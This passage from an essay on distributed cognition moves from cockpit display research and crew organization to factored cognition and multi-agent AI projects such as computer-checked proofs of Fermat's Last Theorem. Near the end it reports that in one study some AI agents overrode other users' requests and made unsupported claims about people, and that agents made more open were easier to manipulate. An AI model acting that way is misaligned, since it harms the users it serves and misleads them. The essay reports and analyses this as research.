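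The group also redesigned the speed tape so that it always ran from the stalling speed at the bottom to the maximum speed at the top, with a box that moved up and down to show the current speed. If the limits were 110 and 250 knots, for example, a speed of 124 knots would put the box a tenth of the way up. The pilot could see without reading the number that the airplane was near the bottom of its speed range.

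To check that nothing was missing, the researchers went through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles and found an IMMI equivalent for all 102 displays and actions that involved the automation. They also predicted that the new display would make some errors impossible and others rarer, and that pilots would need less training.

### Did the new display work?

The group installed the IMMI in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center and planned to have 747-400 airline pilots fly the same trip with the new display and with the existing one. The trip, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, would involve no equipment failures, but the controllers' instructions would lead crews into situations that had confused pilots before. For example, just after the airplane had turned about 100 degrees, a controller would ask for another 10 degrees while the heading marker was still pointing back toward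 the old heading.

Hutchins reports that preliminary testing began in the summer of 1995. NASA then took the simulators out of service that fall, and the grant ended before they were available again, so the planned comparison did not happen. Yet on his website, Hutchins writes that the group "conducted a head-to-head comparison" of the two interfaces. Neither account describes any participants, measurements or results.

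The NASA report is probably more reliable, because Hutchins wrote it soon after the work and explained in it why the study stopped. The website may refer to the preliminary tests or to a step-by-step comparison that the researchers did on paper. NASA's *Flight Simulation Year in Review FY97* (1997) and *FY98* (1998) do not list the comparison among their experiments either.

The display therefore shows that the theory can be used to guide a detailed design and make testable predictions, but not that the predictions were right. Even a completed study would have favored the display in one respect, since the group had chosen many of the situations because its display was meant to fix them. But the group also included a descent in which it thought its "awkward" vertical-speed control might be harder to use than Boeing's.

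Hutchins also acknowledged that the screen looked busy, that cockpits have little spare room, and that a pilot reaching for a small symbol in turbulence might touch the wrong one.

A few other redesigned interfaces did better in tests and removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, according to *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021). Manufacturers have still changed little in their newest jets, largely for economic reasons.

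One part of the idea, a side view of the planned flight path, now appears in some Boeing and Airbus airliners. This view would make it easier to anticipate an unexpected level-off. Hutchins describes the IMMI as an early contribution to such displays, but that doesn't show that either manufacturer took the idea from him.

### Removing a pilot

Airlines and manufacturers have also considered a much larger change, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls, so the change would let airlines carry fewer pilots.

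Research published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2025 concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. The problems included fatigue, the sudden illness of the only pilot on duty, the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up, the loss of cross-checking, and unattended controls when the pilot uses the toilet. The agency turned to technology that could make two-pilot cockpits safer, and said that this might later allow it to reconsider the question.

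The agency found that the case for the safety of flying with one pilot was incomplete. It did not show that such flying can never be safe. The problems it listed resemble a list of what the second pilot does, much of which appears in no job description. An engineer replacing that pilot would have to plan for the official duties and also for listening to the radio, questioning a badly timed request for flaps, and noticing that a colleague has gone quiet.

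Automation has successfully taken over people's work before. Airliners once carried a flight engineer, like the one in the 727 simulator, and now fly safely with two pilots. They can also land automatically in fog too thick for any pilot to see the runway. But designers removed the engineer by automating most of the panel he watched, and they kept two pilots who could still check each other.

### Designing for crews that reorganize themselves

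Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, propose that designers work out which divisions of work are possible, instead of looking for one best division. The equipment, teams, training and automation should then support all of them, so that the crew can choose among them at the time. The reason is that unexpected events do the most damage to systems such as hospitals and warships, and a designer cannot write a procedure for an event that nobody has foreseen.

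They record these arrangements in a "diagram of work organization possibilities". It extends cognitive work analysis, a method that describes the limits people must work within but doesn't prescribe each step. On a ship like the one Hutchins studied, the diagram might show that the plotter, the recorder or the navigator could calculate the true heading, but that a sailor out at the side of the ship could not, because he can't see the deviation table. The designer could accept that limit or give the sailor a copy of the table. Either way, if a breakdown forced the crew to reorganize, they would already know who could take on which task.

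There is good evidence that crews reorganize. Naikar and Elix draw on a study of aircraft carriers by Gene Rochlin and colleagues. The carriers had a strict formal hierarchy, but during complex operations, junior sailors with the right information made critical decisions without waiting for approval. In a large fire department, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that the first captain to arrive took command and built an organization to fight the fire. People changed roles as the fire developed, and senior officers let more expert juniors make decisions. Surgical teams similarly leave some tasks unassigned until they see how the operation is going.

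These are observations of people at work, none of whom used the diagram. They show that crews reorganize and suggest that it helps, but they don't show that a crew would do better with equipment designed by this method than with ordinary equipment. Naikar and Elix leave it to future research to validate their ideas and find out whether industry can use them. Experiments have found that displays designed with the older parts of cognitive work analysis can improve performance, but designing a display is different from designing a flexible organization.

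The fire department also set limits on improvisation. Crews could break a standard procedure if this served the department's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone. One firefighter described a rescue in which crews sprayed a fire from opposite sides, which the rules forbid because one team can push the fire toward the other. A design that made this impossible would have prevented some accidents, but it might also have prevented the rescue.

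The *McCain* shows how hard the proposal would be to carry out. Its controls were unusually flexible, since either station could steer or run the engines, and the captain used that flexibility as the situation changed. But the crew lacked a clear sign of which arrangement was in effect. Naikar and Elix insist on designing displays and training together with the organization to prevent this problem. A simulator experiment could test whether that approach works. One group of crews would have controls that allow only a fixed division of work, another would have flexible controls, and a third would have flexible controls that also make each transfer obvious to everyone on the bridge. All three groups would then face a failure that the designers had not been told about.

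## What do the studies imply for splitting up an AI system's reasoning?

The engineers who redesigned ship bridges and cockpits could first study working crews. People who want to divide an AI system's reasoning into small tasks rarely have a comparable team to copy, so they have to decide what the tasks are, what each worker sees and how the answers fit together.

Ought, the nonprofit research group that promotes factored cognition, uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. A recipe for judging whether a drug works might first list the trials, then ask separately for each one how many patients took part, whether they were randomly assigned to get the drug, and how many recovered. Separate copies of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could each answer one question without seeing the others. A last step would combine the answers.

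### Checking steps instead of answers

The main reason to split up an AI system's reasoning is to make the system easier to supervise. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and can check, from outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole and judge by their final results. A ship's officer who can see the bearings and the three lines, and not just the plotted position, is supervising a process. For a forecast twenty years ahead, people may be able to check only the process, because the outcome won't be known in time.

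Checking small steps can help a great deal. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, and workers have an independent 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong. All 100 will be right only about 37 percent of the time. If a checker catches and fixes nine in ten errors, this rises to about 90 percent. But the calculation assumes that each error is visible within its own step. Someone who checked the navigation team's additions one at a time would have found nothing wrong, even though the team's formula lacked a term.

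Keeping the workers apart also helps a supervisor follow the reasoning. Each worker in a factored system can use only what the recipe passes to it, so a supervisor who reads those messages knows everything that one step could have learned from another. When a single model answers a question and then explains its answer, the explanation may leave out what actually produced it. Factored cognition loses some of the overhearing that helps crews catch mistakes, but it leaves a more complete record.

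Ought first tried the idea on people. LessWrong's index page *Ought* lists *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, and an update by Evans on experiments with "factored evaluation of arguments". In a relay, one person works on a problem for a short time, and then another continues from the first person's notes. This is a hard test because, after ten minutes on a problem, a person usually understands more than they have written down. The natural comparison is one person working for the same total time. These experiments date from around 2020, when people had to stand in for language models. Developers can now test the models directly.

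### The argument from inherited tools

The studies of crews suggest a skeptical argument about factored cognition. It is an inference from the fieldwork, not a finding:

1. Crews divide their thinking well because they inherit tools and procedures that other people refined over a long time.
2. Open-ended reasoning has no such stock.
3. A newly designed division of open-ended reasoning will therefore do badly.

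Crews inherit a lot. Bazerman, in Keller and Bazerman, describes ship navigation as an activity "developed over tens of centuries" and says that nobody can understand an action on the bridge without examining the history built into its tools. But the team that lost its gyrocompass found a new and efficient way to share the arithmetic during a single harbor entry, and Bazerman notes that the improvised procedures rapidly settled into new regularities. So a good division of labor can be new, at least if the people making it know an old formula and can see when the results look wrong.

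That suggests looking at what a task offers the people who divide it, as well as how old the division is. The table compares three kinds of work. The middle column describes projects in which AI agents translate a published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check.

| | Navigation team | Formal proof project | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same cycle every few minutes | New theorems, but always the same kind of job | Perhaps a new recipe each time |
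| Known method | Geometry that every navigator uses | A published proof to follow | Often none |
| Feedback | Lines that fail to meet, and the depth of the water | A computer accepts or rejects each proof | Somebody's opinion, or events years later |
| Shared knowledge | Senior sailors have done the junior jobs | Agents share a model and can read one another's work | Workers may share a model but see only their own pieces |
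| Novelty | Occasional breakdowns | Gaps and errors in the published proof | Much of the work |

Open-ended reasoning also has some inherited tools. Lawyers, accountants and doctors who review clinical trials all work from procedures that their predecessors improved, and language models learn from text that describes many of these procedures. The bigger difference from navigation is in feedback. A plotter learns within a minute that three lines don't meet, while someone who writes a procedure for choosing a country's energy policy may never find out whether it included the right questions.

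### How agents divided Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, released the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of agents, which are copies of Claude that can run programs and act on the results, wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify the logic.

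The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built for dividing up proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The work went roughly like this:

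- An agent wrote a statement in Lean, and other agents usually checked that it was true as written.
- An agent then either proved the statement directly or split it into smaller ones and proved that these together implied it.
- The platform showed which pieces were still open, so that any agent could take one.
- Once agents had proved all the pieces, the platform marked the larger statement as proved.

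With this arrangement, agents can work at the same time on tasks that depend on one another. If theorem T relies on lemma L, one agent can prove T from L while another is still working on L, because the first needs only the statement of L. Related tasks can therefore be "mostly independent", in Ought's phrase, if the boundary between them is precise enough that an agent working on one can ignore how the other gets done.

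L may be false, which would make the proof of T useless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, includes several near misses. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Later that day, about an hour and a half before the project finished, an agent objected to a different lemma, and the agent that had approved it found its own mistake.

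Lean also checked the division of the work. An agent had to prove that the pieces together implied the theorem. The sailor who measured four hours' travel when he should have planned a return trip would have failed this check, since his measurement was correct but did not imply an answer to the question. In open-ended reasoning, a person can judge that five sub-questions seem to cover a problem, but no program can confirm it.

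An agent working on one theorem had a task closer to a research assignment than to reading three digits off a scale. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems on the platform and about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside their proofs, or roughly 18 per theorem. Anthropic reports that the run took about six billion output tokens (the words and parts of words that a model writes), or about 200,000 per theorem.

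The agents also reviewed one another's statements, argued about estimates and suggested easier routes. On day 10, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that the project had estimated would take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the difficult part. An agent that knew only its current task could not have noticed that. The successful arrangement therefore combined precise boundaries between tasks with a wide horizon of observation, and only the boundaries are characteristic of factored cognition.

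### What the agents inherited

The agents also started with a large body of other people's work. They followed a 1995 exposition of the proof by the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem at Imperial College London. The agents built on Mathlib, a community library of proofs in Lean, and adapted 106 files from two human projects. Anthropic says the plan of the main milestones closely follows Wiles's original proof, so mathematicians had already made the most important decisions about how to divide the problem.

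People contributed little during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular result soon. The agents divided the large steps into thousands of smaller ones and revised these divisions as they worked. On day 7 the total number of proved theorems dropped because the agents had restructured the tree of statements.

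The skeptic can accept all of this, since the project had the sort of inheritance that the skeptic considers necessary. But that inheritance was mathematical. The agents had no long tradition of working together on proofs, and they coordinated through a new platform. The project arrived at a way of organizing their work after a few failed attempts, whereas a navy took generations to arrive at its way of organizing a bridge.

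The division may not have made the work easier for people to supervise. Excluding automatically generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million lines, which would take someone a year to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Random sampling would also be likely to miss rare errors. If one of the 29,511 theorems were bad, an inspector who picked 100 at random would have about one chance in 300 of finding it. The steps were useful for supervision because a program could check all of them.

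People still have some checking to do when a program verifies a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote it. In particular, somebody has to check that the Lean statement is the theorem people care about. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement matched Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparing one line is much easier for a human supervisor than reading 10.5 million lines.

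### The enormous theorem

A second project worked on a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists all the finite groups that mathematicians cannot break down further. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In October 2026 Axiom released a complete version in Lean, 43.1 million lines long, after its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days.

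Axiom gave the agents the overall division of the proof at the start. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows this blueprint, which has 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news account from 虎嗅网, adds that the system split the proof into about 380 tasks. Each task would average more than 110,000 lines of Lean, so the agents must have divided them much further.

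The plan seems to have been incomplete. The count on the project's page is now 715 papers and books, about five times the number in the blueprint. If the two figures count the same kind of thing, the agents or their directors had to add many works that nobody had listed in advance.

A team based mainly at Tsinghua University has tried starting with less preparation. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes the team's system, FormaTheoria, which reads the scattered literature on the same classification and works out for itself which results depend on which. Between January and August 2026 it formalized four major theorems. The network for the last theorem has 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, about six per statement, and its longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep.

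FormaTheoria keeps a map of the proof and records failed approaches in it so that agents don't repeat them. It runs independent tasks in parallel and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. When several tasks need the same result, it computes that result once, just as the navigation team worked out the ship's true heading once for all three landmarks. With these three methods, the system was 4.2 times as fast as without parallel work. It stops and refers anything doubtful to a person.

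These projects also add to the stock of shared tools. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a library of about 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians began in 2005. Other agents can now import its theorems. So a field can quickly acquire a large set of reliable, shared tools once people have written down the knowledge and a computer can check the translation. Building such a library for history or public policy would be much harder, because a computer cannot check most of the claims.

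### Routine work and discovery

A skeptic could also say that formalizing a known proof is routine. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" compared with finding new mathematics. Latour expected the same objection to the study of sailors.

He replied that discoveries, too, belong to whole communities. "Laboratories think, communities discover," he wrote in Keller and Bazerman, arguing that an isolated scientist has no more right to say "eureka" than a lone sailor has to say "I compute". If he is right, we might learn about discovery as well as routine work from the navigation studies.

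The original classification of finite simple groups fits his view well, since no single mathematician could have produced it. But it gives only limited support to factored cognition, because those mathematicians spent years in training, read one another's papers and chose many of their own problems, rather than each being given a small question without seeing the rest of the work. A community can make a discovery even if no one could have planned the steps in advance.

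The same history shows how long a community can share a mistake. According to 虎嗅网, mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but it still had a gap, which took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill. Axiom's project then found 34 places where the published record needed more than minor corrections. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim in a 1986 proof was false.

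The repair needed a new theorem, which the project proved using ideas that the mathematician Ronald Solomon had published in 1976. Routine work led to this discovery because translating every line made the gap impossible to skip. The discovery was of a limited kind, because the agents knew what the missing piece had to accomplish and could tell when they had it.

AI systems also produce new mathematics. Anthropic says recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, did so, and contrasts it with its own work on Fermat. This doesn't show how much such discoveries owe to dividing the reasoning among many workers and how much to the ability of a single strong model.

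### When several models do better than one

Experiments that compare teams with single models can distinguish between those two explanations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is a point in favor of factored cognition, which relies on agents treating one another as tools.

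In an experiment described in a Chinese account, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the coordinated version, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, while a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. In the other, agents searched in parallel without communicating.

| | Agents on their own | Coordinated team |
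|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Output tokens | About 6.5 million | About 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |

Within the core directories that the other agents had been told to search, the team and those agents were about equally efficient at finding flaws. The team looks three times as efficient overall largely because it was free to search elsewhere, and about half of its finds were outside those directories. Whoever assigned the directories drew the boundaries too narrowly, and agents with fixed assignments could not correct that. The fixed search still had some value, since it found nine flaws that the team missed, and only 12 turned up in both sets.

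Searching for flaws is easy to divide because one agent rarely needs another's result. The same study found that adding agents did not automatically help when tasks depended on one another. Groups sometimes avoided conflict by splitting into completely separate areas, but this also ended their cooperation.

Teams had more trouble when each agent held only part of the information. Suppose five agents all know the same three points in favor of plan A, and each also knows a different point in favor of plan B. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, so it prefers A. If the agents pool what they know, they have five points for B and three for A. In Anthropic's tests of teams with scattered information, even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent given all the facts. Making the agents more skeptical led them to suppress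 correct objections, and making them more open made them easier to manipulate. Human crews face the same trade-off, but they have ranks, duties and histories with one another to help them decide whom to believe.

The agents also behaved very similarly because they ran on similar models. A crew whose members all have the same training has the same drawback. The copy of the model that combines the answers could do each subtask as well as the copy that did it, just as a plotter knows how to take bearings. But a second reading adds little if both copies tend to misread the same sentence.

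A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that served different people. It simulated everyday tasks, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

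A ship's officer would recognize the remedies. When agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint a team leader and state the priorities clearly. In the food-ordering task, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. The airline rule that one pilot keeps pointing at the altitude window until the other repeats the number works similarly, because the step can't be finished until the information has arrived. These results don't count directly against factored cognition, whose workers all help answer the same question, but they suggest that splitting a task has drawbacks even when each worker could do the whole task.

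Teams of agents can nonetheless accomplish a lot on large engineering projects. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that translates code in the C language into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the resulting compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. This task also came with inherited knowledge and quick feedback, because C is well documented and a compiler either produces a working program or doesn't. One project without a comparison can't show how much the team added to what a single agent would have done.

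### Letting machines choose the division

A program can design the division instead of people. It can propose ways of splitting a task, try them on practice problems, score the results, alter the best ones and repeat. This resembles how a practice evolves on a ship, except that it takes hours instead of generations and keeps a record of the failures.

The best score from such a search can easily be too high. Suppose the search tries 200 divisions on 100 practice problems, and each division would solve 70 percent of such problems in the long run. Luck alone would typically shift a score by four or five points. If luck affects each division's score independently, the best of the 200 would probably score about 82 or 83 percent. A fair test therefore needs fresh problems. It also needs to compare the chosen division with one designed by people and with a single model given the same token budget.

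A repeat of the Fermat project comes close to testing whether agents can organize themselves better than people organize them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. The lead agent was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 were helpers. The agents shared an ordinary database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work.

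The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original run. It used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. Earlier agents had failed without a special platform that people had designed for them, but this team did not need it.

But several things had changed at once. The model was newer, and there were far more agents. The agents also started with a list containing the theorem and 59 milestones, along with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. People had again supplied the top level of the division, and this time the agents inherited the results of other agents. The experiment shows that a capable model can handle the lower levels, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from a better division of labor.

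The comparison between the two searches for security flaws has a similar limit. The coordinated agents chose where to look and gradually developed their own tools and specialties, but within the same directories they had not yet overtaken the uncoordinated search. Anthropic expects such teams to do so as models improve.

Both tasks gave the agents a reliable way to tell success from failure, and an automatic search for good recipes needs one too. If the only score for an answer about energy policy is how convincing a reader finds it, the search will favor recipes that produce convincing answers, whether or not they are right. The skeptical argument is strongest in such cases, because a long tradition of practice would not have helped much either. For example, sailors used badly spaced log lines for decades until somebody measured the Earth.
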